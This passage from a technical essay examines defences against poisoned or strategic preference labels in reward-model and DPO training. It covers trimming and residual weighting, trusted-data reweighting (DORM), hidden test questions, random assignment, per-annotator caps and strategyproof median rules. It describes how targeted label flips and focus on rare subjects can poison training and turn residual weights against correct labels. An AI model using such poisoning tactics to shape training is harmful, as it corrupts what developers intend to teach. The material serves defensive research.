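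| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO, regularized | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K, regularized | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K, regularized | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| DR-DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trim-K does very well against high-impact flips because that attack flips exactly the comparisons that Trim-K removes. The remaining 0.018 comes from discarding 30% of the data. Trim-K gives the same figure on clean labels when the developer wrongly assumes 48,000 flips, and Soft-Trim-K gives 0.007.

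Under the targeted attack, trimming removed only 42% of the flipped labels, which reduced their share from 30% to 25%, and it also discarded nearly 28,000 correct labels. Trim-K did worse than no defence when used without regularization. Adding trimming to regularization reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118, but regularization alone had already reduced it from 0.289 to 0.130, which is 93% of the total improvement.

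The DR-DPO result matters most for residual weights because, with the setting used here, DR-DPO weights each label in proportion to the probability that the model gives it. A label at a margin of −3 therefore gets a twentieth of the weight of one at a margin of 3, and its pull is redescending. Against targeted flips, DR-DPO ended up almost four times as far from the clean policy as DPO with equal weights. KLDPO, which gives more weight to labels that fit badly, ended up much closer, at a distance of 0.107. WDPO, which penalises sensitivity to small changes in the features, ended up slightly closer still. But both were already about 0.09 away from the clean policy before anyone flipped a label, so most of their distance comes from the defence itself.

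This is one attack on one dataset, and Yang and colleagues did not test R3M or RW-DPO. Still, the result fits the earlier arithmetic, in which discounting by residual strengthened whichever side the first fit favoured. rDPO shows a similar reversal, with the best result on random flips, which its correction is designed for, and the worst on targeted ones.

When a targeted attack flipped only 5% of labels in samples of 6,000 comparisons from three datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, regularized Trim-K ended up at least twice as far from the clean policy as plain DPO. It clearly beat plain DPO on all three datasets only when the attacker flipped 20% or 30% of labels. A team that expects a few percent of malicious labels would therefore probably lose accuracy by using regularized Trim-K.

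No attack in these tests avoided the comparisons that Trim-K removes, although the bound covers that case. The guarantee also does not extend to neural networks, where the gradient shift changes as the features change during training. A preliminary test used a network of eight hidden units, far smaller than a reward model with billions of parameters. Under a 30% attack, regularized trimming reduced the divergence from 0.141 to 0.115, and recomputing the scores every 500 steps reduced it to 0.106.

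### Letting trusted comparisons choose the weights

Developers cannot tell from feature scores which labels are wrong. To do that, they need some labels from outside the suspect data. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted validation set to choose the weights for training a reward model. The model predicts ratings instead of choices, so training is a weighted least-squares fit, as in classical IRLS.

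DORM's initial weights resemble residual weights. DORM runs the model several times with random units switched off and takes the variance of the predictions as the uncertainty $u$. The disagreement $q$ is the distance from the average prediction to the label, divided by the range of the predictions. The weight is $e^{u-\gamma q}$, where $\gamma$ sets how strongly disagreement counts, so a label that contradicts a confident model gets the least weight. In a check on HelpSteer2, comparisons that people found close had an average $u$ of 0.23 and $q$ of 0.34, while artificially corrupted ones had 0.14 and 0.62. With $\gamma=1$, these averages would give a weight of 0.90 for the close comparisons and 0.62 for the corrupted ones.

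The second stage adjusts the weights so that a model trained with them does well on the validation set, with a penalty for moving far from the initial weights. Doing this exactly would mean retraining the model for every change in the weights. DORM avoids that by training two copies side by side, one on the weighted training data and the other on the same data plus the validation set. A training example gains weight if the copy trained with the validation set fits it better than the other copy does, and loses weight if that copy fits it worse.

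The length example from the previous section shows why this can succeed where residuals fail. Among 30 comparisons in which the accurate answer was shorter, 20 labels wrongly favoured the longer answer. Add 15 trusted labels for the accurate answer:

| Labels | Loss without trusted data | Loss with trusted data | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong labels | 0.41 | 0.81 | Down |
| 10 correct labels | 1.10 | 0.59 | Up |

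With the trusted data, the wrong labels lose weight instead of the correct ones, and knowing the rule does not help an attacker who cannot change the 15 trusted labels.

DORM's results also favour trusted data over residuals. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with 12 billion parameters on 50,000 examples from five datasets and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
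| Ordinary | 85.3% |
| Initial weights only | 86.4% |
| Weights chosen on the validation set, with no initial weights | 89.1% |
| Both | 90.2% |

The first two models also trained on the validation data, so the third model's better performance was not simply due to having more data. Choosing weights raised the time per pass from about 2.4 to 3.5 hours.

In a separate test with a smaller model, DORM beat ordinary training by 2.7 points with no added flips and by 3.6 points with 10,000 of the 50,000 training labels flipped at random. Most of the 3.6-point lead was therefore present without the added flips.

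One reason may be that DORM, as tested, weights each dataset rather than each label. It can lower the weight of an unhelpful dataset, but a few malicious labels in a good dataset keep their full weight. The validation examples also came from the same five datasets, so they may share some of the same errors. OffsetBias, built to counter common biases in AI judges, ended with the lowest weight of the five. That might be correct, or the validation set might contain too few of the cases that OffsetBias was meant to fix.

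Using one weight per annotator would be a natural compromise, since it needs far fewer trusted comparisons than using one per label. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) proposes a related two-level method without a separate trusted set. This saves labelling but gives up the outside information that makes such weights hard to game.

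Trusted comparisons protect only the subjects they cover. If a developer draws 1,000 of them at random, a subject that makes up 0.1% of the data will supply about one. An attacker who knows this will target rare subjects, so the trusted set should include extra comparisons on those subjects.

### Test questions with known answers

A developer can also check annotators by mixing trusted comparisons into their ordinary work. AI companies publish little about how they do this. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author at Meta, describes the current system as relying on an honour code or on cumbersome expert checks. Nvidia's filtering for HelpSteer3-Preference, described earlier, kept the annotations that agreed most with each other, a consensus rule that would favour a coordinated group.

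Liu and colleagues conclude that good test questions have clear answers and look like ordinary tasks. The first requirement follows from a simple model in which an annotator either judges properly or guesses on each question. If 98% of careful people give the same answer to a question, someone who guesses half the time will give that answer 74% of the time. About 16 such questions separate the two kinds of annotator with error rates of around 5%. If careful people split 60 to 40, the half-time guesser gives the majority answer 55% of the time, compared with 60% for a careful annotator, and reaching the same error rates would take over 1,000 questions.

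Test questions should be disguised because people can behave well when they recognise a test. In experiments with annotators recruited online, Liu and colleagues found that disguised questions revealed behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which instruct people to select a particular option. They used reward models to help find suitable questions. A person should check these questions, since a reward model that favours long answers could favour questions that reward the same bias.

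Liu and colleagues analyse a contract that pays annotators a bonus if their quality, as estimated from test questions, passes a threshold. Because annotators adjust their effort to the test, the company's loss from imperfect monitoring shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of test questions. Going from 20 to 80 questions cuts this loss by a little under 60%.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies hidden audit questions for people who check AI output. In its basic model, effort equals the audit rate times the bonus, so a company that audits half as often has to double the bonus to get the same effort. In simulations where annotators responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as the company assumed, their effort fell in proportion but did not disappear.

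A company cannot easily test or pay unvetted users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) filters and weights their labels using a quality signal based on performance gaps between models. A user who often prefers the weaker model's answers is probably not reading carefully.

These checks catch carelessness better than manipulation. Test questions need clear answers, so an attacker who lies only on close calls will pass every one. The questions do make it harder to earn trust first and abuse it later, as long as they continue throughout the project and appear in each new subject.

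### Random assignment and caps

Most of the attacks in the previous section required a majority of the labels in a small region, which is difficult to obtain under random assignment. If attackers supply 10% of all labels, the chance that they supply at least 16 of the 30 that matter in the length example is below one in 100 million. Rare features remain exposed. Among phrases that appear in only five comparisons, the attackers will supply at least three of the five labels for about nine phrases in every thousand, though they cannot choose which ones.

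Repeated labelling helps for the same reason. The same attackers hold the majority on 10% of comparisons when each comparison has one label, 2.8% when it has three and 0.9% when it has five. None of this helps if honest annotators share the bias.

A cap on each annotator's share of the total weight limits the damage from anyone who gets past the other checks. In the log-linear model, someone who holds a share $c$ of the weight and flips every label shifts the average gradient by at most $c$ times the largest score $s$, whatever they know about the rule. The cap also limits the influence an annotator can gain from a high reliability estimate. In MultiPref, with 227 annotators, the average share is 0.44%, so a cap of 1% would leave most people unaffected. Ten colluding accounts could still reach 10% together, and the cap gives no protection if one person can open any number of accounts.

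### Rules that remove the reward for lying

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that annotators become strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers, and says developers should therefore design payments, sampling and aggregation together. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

Ordinary averaging is not strategyproof, so an annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give an example with two annotators and two features in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The first annotator values only the first feature, and the second annotator values only the second feature. Answer A has a half of each feature, while answer B has three quarters of the first and none of the second. With honest reports, A wins by a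 total of 1 to 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the reported totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B. B then wins, which raises the first annotator's value from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.5 to 0. In larger examples, one strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

Complete protection can greatly reduce annotators' total satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable total. The proof uses a classic theorem from voting theory, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

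They therefore settle for approximate protection, using medians:

1. Fit a separate linear reward to each annotator's labels.
2. Put a confidence region around each fit.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators, allowing each fit to vary within its region.
4. Choose the policy that does best in the worst case those medians allow.

Suppose five annotators put weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on length. The mean and the median are both 0.4. If the last annotator reports 3 instead, the mean rises to 0.88 but the median stays at 0.4. The guarantee requires that a policy can vary the average level of each feature independently of the others, which is rarely possible with real text. Some incentive to lie also remains, and it shrinks with $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of labels per annotator.

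The loss of accuracy is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The first term comes from using a median instead of a mean, and the second from fitting each person separately. With ten features and 100 annotators, the first is 0.32. Ignoring constants, reducing the second to the same level would take a million labels from each annotator. The two terms give an upper bound, and the real loss may be much smaller, but the support for the method is theoretical so far. A less demanding variant would divide the annotators at random into nine groups, train a reward model on each group's labels, and use the median score. One malicious person could then corrupt only one of the nine models, although the theorem would no longer apply.

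A median can also ignore minorities. If 80 annotators prefer short answers and 20 prefer detailed ones, the median reflects only the majority's view. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that two other rules are strategyproof when each person's preferences are linear in known features. One holds a separate vote on each choice the system will face, so exaggeration gains nothing. The other picks a participant at random and follows that person's preferences. A single model can reproduce this lottery's average effect, which in this example would mean favouring the detailed answer 20% of the time. The lottery also caps each person's influence, since someone with a 1% chance of being picked has 1% of the influence whatever they report. The paper does not address how to estimate preferences from noisy labels.

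Strategyproofness removes the incentive to lie, but some attackers do not need to lie. A person who wants the model to give harmful answers can report that preference honestly under any of these rules.

### Combining the defences

The main change to make is in what residuals are used for. Since an attacker can turn residual weights against correct labels, a large residual should prompt a second opinion before it costs a label its weight. A team could proceed as follows:

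1. Assign comparisons at random, mix in test questions throughout, and collect two extra labels on a random 5% of comparisons.
2. Have careful reviewers label 2,000 trusted comparisons, with extra examples of short answers, refusals and rare subjects. Use half to choose settings and keep the other half for the final test.
3. Compute the feature differences and get a second label for the 1% of comparisons where they are largest. Removing these comparisons would lose useful information.
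4. Compute residuals with models that have not seen the labels in question, as in the earlier training schedule, and flag the strongest contradictions.
5. Send each flagged comparison to another randomly chosen annotator, without showing the first label, and add the new label to the data. Restore full weight if the two agree, and apply the residual weight if they do not.
6. Cap every annotator's share of the total weight at 1%.
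7. Choose the strength of the residual weights on the first half of the trusted set, with no reweighting as one of the options.

In the length example, step 4 would flag the ten correct labels. If the new annotators are 90% accurate, they will confirm about nine of them and add nine more labels for the accurate answer. The wrong answer would then lead by about 21 to 18 instead of 20 to 10. Dropping the flagged labels would have left no labels against it. If 13% of labels are flagged, the procedure needs about 24% more labels in total, plus the trusted set. Each part of the procedure has some support, but nobody appears to have tested the parts together.

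### What to log, and when to stop

For every label, the team should store the annotator, the date, the residual, the version of the model that produced it, and each factor in the final weight. Without these it cannot reconstruct an attack later. It should also train an unweighted model on the same labels, including the new ones, so that any difference comes from the weights. The following records can then show whether the residual weights are doing harm:

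| Record | Reason to switch the residual weights off |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of both models on the unused trusted comparisons | The weighted model has no clear lead |
| Accuracy on short answers, refusals and rare subjects | The weighted model is clearly worse on any of them |
| Second labels on flagged and randomly chosen comparisons | New annotators reject flagged labels hardly more often than random ones |
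| Flags per annotator, alongside test scores | Most flags fall on people who pass the tests |
| Flags from two different initial fits, one of them trained on trusted data | Fewer than half of the flags match |

A clear lead is one larger than chance would produce. If the two models order 10% of the 1,000 unused comparisons differently, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a lead of less than two points is weak evidence. The cutoff of one half in the last row is a matter of judgment, and a team should choose its own before seeing the results.

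Teams that remove whole annotators should also count how many majority verdicts change. Ghafouri and colleagues found that 18.6% changed after they removed inconsistent annotators. A change that large would be a reason to review the affected prompts by hand before training on the filtered data.

Weekly totals of each annotator's weight can reveal someone who builds up trust and then moves to a new subject. A sudden change is a reason to add more test questions in the new subject. Random assignment, test questions and caps do not depend on residuals, so the team can keep them when it switches off the residual weights.
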